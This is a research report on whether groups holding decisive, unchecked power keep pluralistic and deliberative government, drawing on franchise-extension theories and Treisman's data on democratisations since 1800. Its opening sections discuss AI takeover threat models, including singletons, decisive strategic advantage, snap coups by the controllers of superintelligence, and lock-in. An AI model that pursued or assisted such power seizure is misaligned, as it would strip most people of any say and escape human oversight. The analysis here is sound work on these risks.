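# Do groups with decisive, unchecked power keep pluralistic and deliberative government?

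## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Decisive power is enough power to prevail over any opposition in a territory, a narrower domain such as a market, or the whole world. Few groups have come close to holding it. Those that have include victorious armies, ruling parties, empires at their height and, occasionally, companies. They could choose whether to keep sharing decisions with people who disagreed with them, since nobody could force them to any longer. Historians and political scientists study what these groups did. People who study artificial intelligence have recently become interested too, because some of them expect advanced AI to give a small group more power than any ruler has had.

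### The terms

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it wants even when others resist. A check is a person, body or force that can stop or reverse a decision of those in power, such as a constitutional court, a mutinous regiment, or a bank that refuses the next loan. The ruling group is the people who jointly hold power.

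By these definitions, a group with decisive power can prevail over any opposition. A court can therefore stop the group only if the group lets it, or if the group splits and part of it sides with the court. Other checks depend on the group in the same way. We therefore need to explain why a ruler would obey a judgment that it could ignore with little harm to itself.

Decision-making is pluralistic when groups with different values and interests each have a real share in decisions. It is deliberative when people argue openly over proposals and the argument can change the outcome. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. Parties that divide the ministries by a fixed quota and never debate have pluralism without much deliberation. There can also be deliberation with little pluralism, as when a committee of like-minded officers argues at length before voting.

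The claim that a regime "kept its institutions" can mean three quite different things. In the weakest sense, the institutions exist formally: there is a constitution, the assembly meets, and elections are held. A ruler gives up almost nothing by allowing this. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how the long-term future might go well, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse remark that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

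A much stronger claim is that some institution can still decide against the ruler and have its decision obeyed. The best evidence is a defeat for the ruler, such as a lost bill, a prosecution of an ally that went ahead, or an election after which the losers left office. An assembly that has never voted down anything the ruler cared about may be independent and happen to agree, but an outsider will struggle to tell its agreement from obedience.

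Deliberation can also be confined to the ruling group. The members of a junta or a party committee may argue freely and even outvote their chairman. Such argument may well prevent blunders, but it gives the people outside the group no say in how they are governed. It can also mislead historians, because the minutes of a lively committee read much like those of a free parliament.

### Where the question comes from

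Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition leaves the singleton's internal constitution open. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) strong enough that nobody could thwart it. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, and their elected representatives could set its goals.

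Bostrom thought the main advantage of a good singleton was that it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that rival states fail to solve. When a single state goes wrong today, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and the rest can see a better example across the border. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might be stable forever. Bostrom added that a good singleton might deliberately keep a diversity of societies within itself as a safeguard. The question is whether anyone in that position would do so.

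The most discussed route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the book, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The guide also discusses Bostrom's distinction between the number of people who work on a project and the number who control it, which matters here because thousands of engineers could build a system that five people control.

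Researchers disagree about whether anyone will obtain such an advantage. In a dissent printed in the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. Patell and Guest (2026) give a military reason for doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, and that requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), however, treats an AI-enabled "strategic monopoly" as a real possibility that would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to a single state's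 will.

The worry applies even without world conquest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the political and military authorities above them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence alongside the more familiar danger of takeover by the AI itself. Human takeover requires obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does whatever its controllers intend, so making AI controllable does not remove the problem and could make it worse. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case as a sequence of acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. A few actors gain power through AI, use it to deprive most people of theirs, and then make the arrangement impossible to contest, partly because AI could replace the soldiers, officials and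 workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The last stage is usually called lock-in, a situation that has become practically impossible to reverse.

A more hopeful line of thought leads to the same problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security* reproduces: reduce the risk of catastrophe and keep it low, then hold a "long reflection" (MacAskill's term), and then set about achieving humanity's potential. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value, locking in as little as possible, before anyone committed civilisation to a course such as settling other stars. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it, and wanted people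 to make that judgment themselves, at least for a very long time. If some disagreements were never resolved, people could compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to bliss.

MacAskill admitted that the structure of such a period still needed a lot of work. One political difficulty is that somebody would have to be able to stop an impatient faction from launching its own ships for ten thousand years. Whoever could do that would hold something close to decisive power, and would still have to keep the debate open to everyone else.

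### Why the answer matters

One might reply that the form of government matters little as long as the people in charge end up wanting the right things. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this seriously. They assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value the future could hold, and ask how humanity might reach one. If nearly everyone, given time and good advice, would reach the correct moral view and want to act on it, then a global dictator probably would too. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

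They do not, for several reasons. People agree today on health and wealth largely because these serve almost any aim, and that agreement should weaken as technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. Superintelligent advisers would help only those who wanted to hear the answer. Wealth alone doesn't seem to turn people towards the general good either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that yield. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them feel no pull to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

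Forethought sees more promise in trade between people who never come to agree. Suppose most people want a familiar, common-sense future, and a small minority wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. The future might then go well by the correct view, whichever it is, even if few people hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the minority could be as small as one person in a million.

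Concentrated power blocks this route, because people have nothing to bargain with if nobody in power shares their view. If a fraction *p* of people hold a view, a ruling group of *n* people picked at random contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a view that one person in a hundred holds, this probability is about 63 per cent with a hundred rulers and just under 10 per cent with ten. For a view that one in a million holds, it is only one in ten thousand even with a hundred rulers. Real ruling groups are not random samples, and people who rise together tend to think alike, so the true probabilities are probably lower for unusual views.

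MacAskill and Moorhouse set out most of the argument's limits. When many groups bargain, one can extort another by threatening to do what the other abhors, and a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. A majority can ban things that only a minority treasures. Two groups that each want every available resource, for different purposes, have little to trade. So pluralism looks closer to necessary than sufficient, and only for people who doubt that everybody's values will converge. The argument supports deliberation less than it supports pluralism, though MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some procedures draw out good reasons while others reward voters for signalling loyalty to their side.

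### How to question the record

This report looks to history because the conduct of groups that had already won decisive power is better evidence than what its likely holders say they intend. Patell and Guest give two reasons to distrust stated intentions. They ask whether the United States could make a credible commitment (a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it) not to destroy its rivals if AI made it dominant. The first reason, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behavior while others constrain it may reveal little about how it would behave once they cannot. The second, the type shift problem, is that officials leave, and those who stay may come to want different things as dominance gets nearer. Both problems apply to a company or a party as much as to a state.

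The historical evidence is still imperfect, because no actor has ever held power that was secure, worldwide and unchecked. Emperors ruled limited territory and had ambitious generals, party leaders had colleagues who could oppose them, and none could escape death. Even now, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* observes, no single institution makes all the important decisions, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Every case is therefore only partial, and four questions help to show how far each one falls short.

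1. Who could still have stopped the actor? The list should include foreign rivals, creditors, the army and the actor's own colleagues, whether or not any law gave them a say. If a ruler shared power while a strong neighbour looked on, the neighbour may be the reason.
2. Who was inside the circle of rights, and who was outside it? An assembly can debate freely and vote honestly while most of the people it governs have no voice in it. Aristotle, to take MacAskill's own example, thought with great care about how to live and still defended slavery.
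3. Could any institution still defeat the actor? This one concerns courts, legislatures, elections and the like, and it separates institutions that could win from those that merely continued to meet.
4. How long did this last? Restraint for five years under the leader who won the war is a different achievement from restraint for a century under successors who never promised anything. The long reflection would need it for thousands of years.

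A clear "yes" would be a group that nobody could have stopped, that gave everyone it ruled a share in decisions, accepted defeat on matters it cared about, and went on like this for generations. Finding one would be surprising. A more realistic answer would identify the conditions under which power-sharing lasted and then ask which of them advanced AI would remove. Failures may be easier to interpret than successes. A ruler who closed the parliament while there were still rivals to fear would presumably have closed it without them too, whereas a ruler who kept it open may have done so because of those rivals. The first inference can be challenged, since some writers think that fear makes rulers harsh and that complete security would improve them.

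One error that could make the answer unreliable is choosing cases because they are famous. In the comments on *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter defended the hope that democracies would survive sudden AI wealth. The commenter argued that the one already rich democracy that then grew rich from natural resources had not become more autocratic, but conceded that this was a sample of one. The opposing side had offered Congo and Nigeria. Both sides had picked countries that readily come to mind. A better method is to define the class first, such as every state that lived mainly off oil, and then count all its members.

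The other error is to count only successes. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide cited Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with better technology can take an empire, and said it was no fluke because it happened twice. Others replied fairly that much of the success was due to disease and large numbers of local allies, but the sample also leaves out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards inland through Florida in 1528, and four survived. It is easy to make the same mistake about sharing power. Someone who looks only at republics that still work today may find that their founders stepped down when they could have stayed, but this leaves out all the republics that did not last because their founders stayed.

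## Why would a group that cannot be forced to share power share it?

Most theorists treat power-sharing as an exchange in which rulers give up some control and get safety, money or better government in return. A group with decisive power may no longer want what the exchange gave it, or may be able to take it without giving anything up. Theorists disagree about what rulers get, so they also disagree about what would happen if outsiders no longer posed a threat. Most of the theories grew out of arguments about British history, and several rely on the same few events as evidence.

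### Promises that a ruler can break

An all-powerful ruler has trouble making promises that people will believe. Buckley and Rasmusen (2000), in *The Uneasy Case for the Flat Tax*, illustrate this with Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign to whom people surrender their weapons in return for peace. Before people disarm, Leviathan can promise to take no more than policing costs. Once they have disarmed, he controls the courts that would enforce the promise and can take whatever he likes, so people who foresee this have no reason to disarm. Hobbes knew that covenants were only "words, and breath" without force behind them, and no one else has the force to hold his sovereign to a promise.

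Unchecked power can hurt the ruler too. Lenders who know that a king can default at will charge him more or refuse to lend. He may therefore do better by accepting a check on his power, because it makes his promises credible. But he gains only if he needs something other people can refuse him, such as loans, taxes or military service.

Buckley and Rasmusen suggest using a progressive income tax to give an unchecked ruler a stake in his subjects' prosperity. They quote the emperor Tiberius, who told his governors that a good shepherd shears his sheep and doesn't skin them. Such a stake gives the ruler a reason not to ruin his subjects, but no reason to consult them.

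### The vote as protection against revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used the same idea to explain why rich men in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer men who would then tax them. They argue that the rich feared revolution and the poor did not trust the rich to keep their promises. The poor could revolt only at certain times, such as in a slump or after a lost war. The rich could have bought them off then, but everyone knew the payments would stop when the danger passed. The vote let the poor set taxes even when they could not threaten revolt.

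In a simplified version with numbers, the poor get 40 in an ordinary period and 60 when the rich pay them the largest transfer possible. The rich cannot offer more because at higher tax rates people would move into work that the state can't tax. A revolution would destroy part of the economy and leave the poor with 50 a period forever. The discount factor is 0.9, so 50 in the next period is worth 45 now. Revolt is possible today, and in each later period it will be possible with probability *q*.

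If the rich promise transfers whenever revolt threatens, the poor get 60 today and can expect 40 + 20*q* in each later period. All the later periods together are worth nine times one of them (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on adds up to 9). The promise is therefore worth 60 + 9(40 + 20*q*) in total. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the steady income with the same value:

40 + 20(0.1 + 0.9*q*) = 42 + 18*q*

The poor compare this with the 50 they would get from revolt. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.44.

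| Chance that revolt is possible in a later period (*q*) | Value of the promise per period | What prevents revolt today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | Only the vote |
| 0.2 | 45.6 | Only the vote |
| 0.6 | 52.8 | The promise |
| 1 | 60 | The promise |

The vote is worth 60 a period, which is always more than a revolt is worth. But the rich prefer to keep power if they can, because they then pay only in dangerous periods and only enough to prevent a revolt. At *q* = 0.6 a transfer of about 15.6 is enough, and at *q* = 1 a transfer of 10 is enough.

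If the poor can always threaten revolt, they get money but no vote, because the rich will have to keep paying them. If they can rarely threaten it, they need a permanent concession, such as the vote, while they have the chance. If they can never threaten it, the rich concede nothing and the poor get 40 forever. In this model, rulers share power only when they are temporarily weak. A group that expects to hold decisive power soon, but does not hold it yet, resembles the rich when *q* is low. To reassure anyone, it would have to hand over something it could not take back.

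The last condition, that nobody can withdraw the vote, is demanding. Acemoglu and Robinson assume it holds, arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. If the rich could withdraw the vote as soon as the danger passed, it would be worth no more than the promise, which is 45.6 when *q* is 0.2. Their own historical account includes such a reversal in France, which adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon carried out his coup in 1851.

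If the poor expect to get the vote at the next crisis, they have more reason to wait rather than revolt. At *q* = 0.2, transfers now and the vote next time are worth about 54.9 a period to them, which is better than revolt. The rich are therefore tempted to put off the vote, but if the poor stop believing it will ever come, the value of waiting falls back to 45.6. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the original analysis.

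The historical evidence is mixed. Years of riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Grey's statements. Germany fits the odd prediction about *q* quite well. It had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, and its rulers responded by creating a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy continued to govern. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after its military collapsed.

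Broader tests give the theory less support. Treisman (2020) reviews several in *Democracy by mistake*. In one, David Art studied 16 Western democratisations and found significant evidence that fear of revolution led to a wider vote in only two, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Adam Przeworski analysed 348 franchise extensions and found that they were more frequent after unrest, but unrest is only one part of the mechanism. Treisman concludes that all the theories of deliberate choice together may explain up to about a third of democratisations since 1800.

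The model also leaves out many motives, such as fear of a colleague, the wish to be seen as a legitimate ruler, and the belief that the poor deserve a say. All the rich people in it are identical and care only about income.

### Sharing power to get better government

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer an explanation that works even if people without votes pose no threat. For example, a country might have 100 citizens with £1 each, of whom 50 can vote. The government can spend the whole £100 on a sewer worth £3 to every citizen, or give the money to particular voters. If one party promises the sewer, its rival can promise slightly more than £3 to each of 33 voters and nothing to anyone else. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17, and nobody builds the sewer.

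If all 100 can vote, the same bribe buys only 33 of the 100 votes, so both parties promise the sewer. The 33 favoured voters are about as well off as before, and the other 17 members of the old electorate gain £3 each. If the original voters don't know which of them the parties will favour, they all have a reason to want the wider vote. The result is less clear-cut in Lizzeri and Persico's full model, but a majority of the elite can still favour reform when the public good is valuable enough. When there is no public good and the parties only divide up money, the elite unanimously opposes reform, because every new voter would claim a share.

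Britain urgently needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities fell to 29. Diseases that started in poor districts also killed people in rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the theory that the vote was a way of promising redistribution, although taxes became more progressive later. Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that fear played a part, but they argue that their explanation does not need it.

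This motive could therefore remain after every outside threat had ended, but it would be weaker in a small elite. The 50 voters in the example could have split the £100 into £2 each, so a sewer worth £3 to each of them was a better use of the money. Five rulers could have had £20 each and would have kept the money instead of building the sewer. The argument also assumes that the elite can get good government only by changing how politicians compete for votes. Rulers who could order officials to build the sewer, and be sure that they did, would not need more voters.

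### Limits that citizens enforce together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats keeping a ruler within the limits he has accepted as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler who needs some public support can rob one group and share the proceeds with another. The victims are too weak to resist alone, and the people who benefit have little reason to help them. Even citizens who dislike the robbery may not resist, because resistance is dangerous and achieves nothing unless many others join in.

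Citizens can solve the problem if they agree beforehand on which acts they will all resist, whoever the victim is. A written constitution helps by publicly stating which acts those are. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear public limits and a bargain that benefits both rulers and citizens among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. The ruler then obeys the limits because he expects to lose power if he doesn't.

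Such limits would disappear if citizens could no longer remove the ruler by acting together. But some rulers who look unbeatable hold power only because their subjects have not united, and they may lose it quickly. It therefore matters whether a group's power comes from superior force or from divisions among everyone else.

The Tories had supported the Crown against the Whigs, but James II of England antagonised both parties, and in 1688 leading men from each invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene. James fled, and Parliament offered the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The resulting settlement became the standard example of credible commitment through North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). According to the paper, the winners wanted secure property and an end to confiscation, and the new institutions let the government promise both believably.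 A rule has quite different effects depending on how easily the ruler can rewrite it.

The clearest change was that Parliament now approved the military budget every year, so the king could no longer finance a war on his own authority. This made the state richer. According to Cox, Fresh and Saiegh's *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (2023), tax revenue tripled within a decade of the revolution and borrowing grew even faster. William, who was fighting France, needed the money and got more of it by giving up some control.

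The 1688 settlement does reasonably well on the four questions from the previous section, at least for property owners. Parliament could stop the king by withholding funds, and it had just helped to replace one. It could defeat him on matters he cared about, and its power over military spending lasted. But the arrangement included few people. Even after the reform of 1832, only 813,000 people could vote, and some 23 million could not. Some historians object that the settlement only moved unchecked power from the king to whichever party had a majority in Parliament.

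The Crown kept a good deal of power too. Cox and colleagues point out that the king received a lifetime income for civil government, which accounted for 27 to 35 per cent of current spending in the peacetime years 1699 to 1701. He could spend it as he liked, and kings used it to buy the loyalty of ministers and members of Parliament. George III spent more than £60,000 on the election of 1780. Parliament took full control of civil spending only in 1831.

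Cox and colleagues see the Reform Act of the following year as another attempt to restrain the Crown, by reducing its influence over elections. Property owners had long refused to pay for professional police because they feared that the king would use them to rule as an absolute monarch. This objection became much weaker once elected representatives controlled the money. In 81 towns that set up forces in 1836, policing averaged 23 per cent of municipal spending in 1837. If this reading is right, the state gained more control over everyone else by sharing power with taxpayers.

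### Rivals inside the ruling group

Even when no outsider threatens a ruling group, its members may fear one another. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) considers a leader who needs followers to win power. They will take risks for him only if they expect him to reward them afterwards, and they can trust him more readily if they could jointly turn on him for cheating any one of them. A leader may therefore want a court or council strong enough to threaten him, at least while he still has rivals to defeat.

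Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), concerns how many supporters a leader needs. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support keeps the leader in office. With £100 million to spend and a coalition of 100 people, a leader can give each of them £1 million. With a coalition of ten million, the same money comes to £10 each, and the leader will do better to spend it on roads or courts that everyone can use.

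In selectorate theory, leaders prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate because they can easily replace a disloyal supporter. Outsiders matter only if they can change how many supporters a leader needs. A leader who needs no supporters has no reason to please anyone, so supporters who expect this to happen have a strong reason to prevent it while the leader still needs them.

Competitive elections can also survive without a threat from the public. In Bidner, Francois and Trebbi's *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015), the only danger to a leader is a coup by insiders. The leader can share money with them, but some benefits of office go only to the person who holds it, so they still have a reason to seize it. Elections give them a chance at office without bloodshed. A leader who loses could refuse to go, since the voters cannot remove him. But they would never elect him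 again, and he would face the risk of a coup with no peaceful way to share office, so he may do better to leave.

This would explain why many countries hold competitive elections but have few other features of democracy. In 2012, 115 countries scored above 0 on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10, but only 51 scored above 8. Bidner and colleagues found that competitive elections usually come before strong limits on the executive or broad participation. Their theory predicts that elections will continue after the threat of a popular uprising has passed, as long as the threat of a coup remains. The contenders for office would then be sharing power mainly with each other, and a leader who was safe from both threats would have no reason to hold the next election.

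Factions may also enlarge the electorate to try to beat each other. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives extended the vote further than the Liberal bill they had helped to defeat a year earlier would have done. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli was seeking votes. The reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the 1868 election. Whatever his motive, Disraeli faced an organised opposition.

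### Motives that need no present threat

A ruler who is safe today may still share power for fear of losing it later. Suppose a ruler gets 100 a year while ruling alone, nothing after falling from power, and 60 under rules that guarantee a share to winners and losers alike. Sharing is better if the chance of keeping sole power is below 60 per cent, but much worse if it is 99 per cent. Decisive power removes this motive for the group, but perhaps not for each member. Five generals who are certain that the army will rule for ever may be much less certain which of them will still hold power next year. They therefore have a reason to grant rights to one another, though not to anyone else.

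*A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) argues that outgoing rulers face the trust problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described, with the roles reversed. The new government can promise to leave the old rulers alone and then tax or prosecute them once they are weak. Outgoing rulers often write a constitution to protect themselves, and 39 of the 80 democratic transitions since 1945 took place under such a constitution. But their successors can declare it illegitimate. Fearon and Francois conclude that the old rulers will leave office only if they keep direct control of enough income that the new government would have to risk violence to take it.

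In the model, rulers who face only a small threat from the public open up because they expect to share in the aid and investment that will follow. They protect themselves by keeping some of their old power, which leaves them able to return. Myanmar's generals did this in their 2008 constitution. They kept a quarter of the seats in parliament, required 75 per cent of its members to approve any amendment, and retained the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The army seized full control again in February 2021.

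Myanmar's generals also wanted legitimacy. The main opposition party boycotted the election of 2010, the army's party took 80 per cent of the vote, and many foreign governments refused to accept that a democratic transition had happened. In 2012 the generals let the opposition contest 45 seats, of which it won 43. Foreign governments then began to ease sanctions, and aid and investment rose sharply. The generals had to allow some real defeats because outsiders could judge the elections and withhold sanctions relief, aid and investment. A ruler who needed nothing from abroad might still want admiration, but could settle for the appearance of consent, especially if no independent observer were left to expose it.

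People who believe that others have a right to a say may share power even with those who can neither hurt nor help them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote after the First World War, but they don't think values explain why poor men got it. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after Britain had begun to, and usually under pressure, so the ideas were not enough by themselves. They may still have affected whom frightened rulers chose to include and how readily they gave way.

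Even in granting women's suffrage, men may have considered how much power they would lose. Lizzeri and Persico cite Lawrence Kenny's finding that American states where women were a smaller share of the population gave them the vote earlier, as one would expect if the men in power were considering how many new votes they would have to compete with. A ruler with decisive power could safely be more generous than these men were, because no concession would endanger him unless he gave up that power itself. But for his generosity to last, his successors would have to share his conviction, and they would have nothing to fear from abandoning it.

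## How often have established rulers given up power by choice?

Established rulers have seldom given up power they could safely have kept, although nobody has an exact count. The fullest evidence comes from Treisman, who examined every country that became markedly more democratic between 1800 and 2015. Scholars disagree about what counts as becoming democratic, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require a country to meet a threshold, such as holding free elections in which at least half of all men can vote. Others require only a large change within three years. Together, the definitions produced 316 episodes, or 270 after excluding 46 that did not match any identifiable reform.

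Treisman wrote a summary of each episode from histories, newspapers, diaries and memoirs, and judged whether the rulers had behaved as any of five theories would predict. According to these theories, rulers share power to prevent a revolution, to get better government, to win votes from a rival party, to persuade people to fight for the country, or to end a long struggle that neither side can win. He also looked for ten kinds of mistake by rulers that might have made them lose control. He rated each judgment from 1 ("very probably no") to 5 ("very probably yes"), and the figures below count only ratings of 4 and 5. A research assistant independently classified 14 of the episodes and found mistakes in the same 12 as Treisman.

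### Reasons and mistakes

| Reason for sharing power | Average share of episodes (%) | Range across the eight definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| To end a long, inconclusive struggle | 16 | 12–24 |
| To promise redistribution and prevent revolution | 5 | 4–6 |
| To win new votes for the ruling party | 5 | 3–8 |
| To motivate people to fight in a war or civil war | 5 | 4–8 |
| To reduce patronage and corruption | 2 | 1–2 |
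| At least one of these | 29 | 22–39 |

Rulers who chose to share or give up power most often did so to escape a deadlock with opponents they could not defeat. Colombia's two main parties agreed in the late 1950s to share office after years of killing, and Poland's communists negotiated with the Solidarity movement in 1989 after failing to suppress it. A group with decisive power could defeat its opponents, so it would not have this reason to compromise.

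The wish for better government is the only reason in the table that doesn't depend on an enemy or rival, and it fits almost none of the cases. One of the few examples is the Ottoman Empire, where the reformer Midhat Pasha complained in 1875 that governors were buying their posts and the palace was consuming millions. He wanted ministers to answer to an elected assembly. A new sultan granted a constitution and a parliament in 1876, but soon banished Midhat, dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution. The test is a little unfair to Lizzeri and Persico, who were explaining why elites widen an existing electorate, not why dictatorships end.

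Mistakes were far more common.

| Ruler's mistake | Average share of episodes (%) | Range across the eight definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26 | 19–30 |
| Using violence that provoked more opposition | 22 | 16–29 |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22 | 19–27 |
| Failing badly in domestic policy | 18 | 15–23 |
| Failing badly in foreign policy | 17 | 14–25 |
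| Alienating civilian allies | 15 | 12–22 |
| Refusing concessions that might have divided opponents | 13 | 9–15 |
| Using too little repression or surveillance | 12 | 10–15 |
| Making concessions that strengthened opponents | 10 | 8–12 |
| Promoting someone who would not, or could not, defend the regime | 8 | 7–12 |
| At least one of these | 74 | 67–85 |

In a later article for the magazine Asterisk, Treisman describes how Louis-Philippe of France lost his throne in 1848. His minister Adolphe Thiers begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of the population. The king refused, a crowd stormed his palace, and he fled to England in disguise. In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. General Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he was sure Britain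 would not fight.

Some political scientists objected that one can call any puzzling action a mistake. The reply, also published in Asterisk, is that to call a choice a mistake, the historian has to show that another available choice would have given the ruler a better chance of keeping power. Hindsight could still bias this judgment, because repression that failed will always look like a mistake. But in half of all the episodes the ruler made at least two mistakes, so mistakes would still have contributed to about half of all democratisations even if every ruler credited with only one had in fact made none.

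Rulers lost power through these mistakes because someone else was able to take advantage. Louis-Philippe lost his throne because Parisians could storm the palace, and Galtieri fell because Britain had a fleet. A ruler with decisive power could be just as vain and badly informed and lose nothing by it. The high figure for mistakes is therefore much better evidence of how precarious dictators have been than of what a secure one would choose.

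### How many had a free choice?

Treisman also sorted the episodes by whether the rulers had meant to reform. On average, he classed 23 per cent as deliberate. This is a broad category, covering any case in which the old ruler was still in place when the reforms began and had made no clear mistake, even if he had little choice. Only about a third of these cases fit any of the five theories. In the others, rulers acted for different reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure. Episodes that fit one of the theories and involved no earlier mistake make up 6 to 15 per cent of the total.

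Many of the rulers in this small group were also under threat. The clearest example of reform to prevent a revolution is South Africa, where F. W. de Klerk negotiated the end of apartheid while fearing widespread unrest. Unforced cases must therefore be even rarer. Deliberate reform in general also seems to have become less common, as at least one of the theories fits 46 per cent of the episodes up to 1926 but only 23 per cent of those since 1963.

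The study covers only successes, so none of these percentages is the chance that a given ruler will give up power. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many rulers had the opportunity. If 20 secure rulers had freely shared power, the data on them would look the same whether another five had refused or another 5,000 had.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, where a regime is the set of rules, written or not, by which leaders gain and keep power. The two most common endings were coups and changes guided by the people in power. Guided changes include elected presidents making themselves dictators as well as dictators introducing elections. Data from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) indicate that only a minority of regime breakdowns since the Second World War led to democracy.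 So many dictatorships fall to other dictators that counting only democratisation as the end of a dictatorship would make dictatorships appear to last twice as long as they do.

About 60 of Treisman's 270 episodes were deliberate, which is roughly 3 per cent of the 1,900 regimes, though this is a very crude estimate. The figure is too low as a share of established dictatorships, because many of the 1,900 regimes were democracies or lasted only a few months. But many of the 60 rulers were under heavy pressure, so it also overstates how often rulers chose freely.

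Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted individual dictators rather than regimes. Of the 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The remaining 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The count omits dictators who died in office or handed over to a successor under the regime's own rules, but few of these exits passed power to anyone outside the ruling group. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the Cold War, and revolts a larger share.

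### Conceding in order to win

A ruling party can give up dictatorship and still expect to stay in office. Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, argue that some of Asia's strongest ruling parties did this. Unlike an army, which has to leave government when it allows democracy, a party can hold a fair election and win it. The ruling parties of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia conceded free elections while they could still resist, and they expected to do well. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) adds the example of Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings went from unelected dictator to freely elected president.

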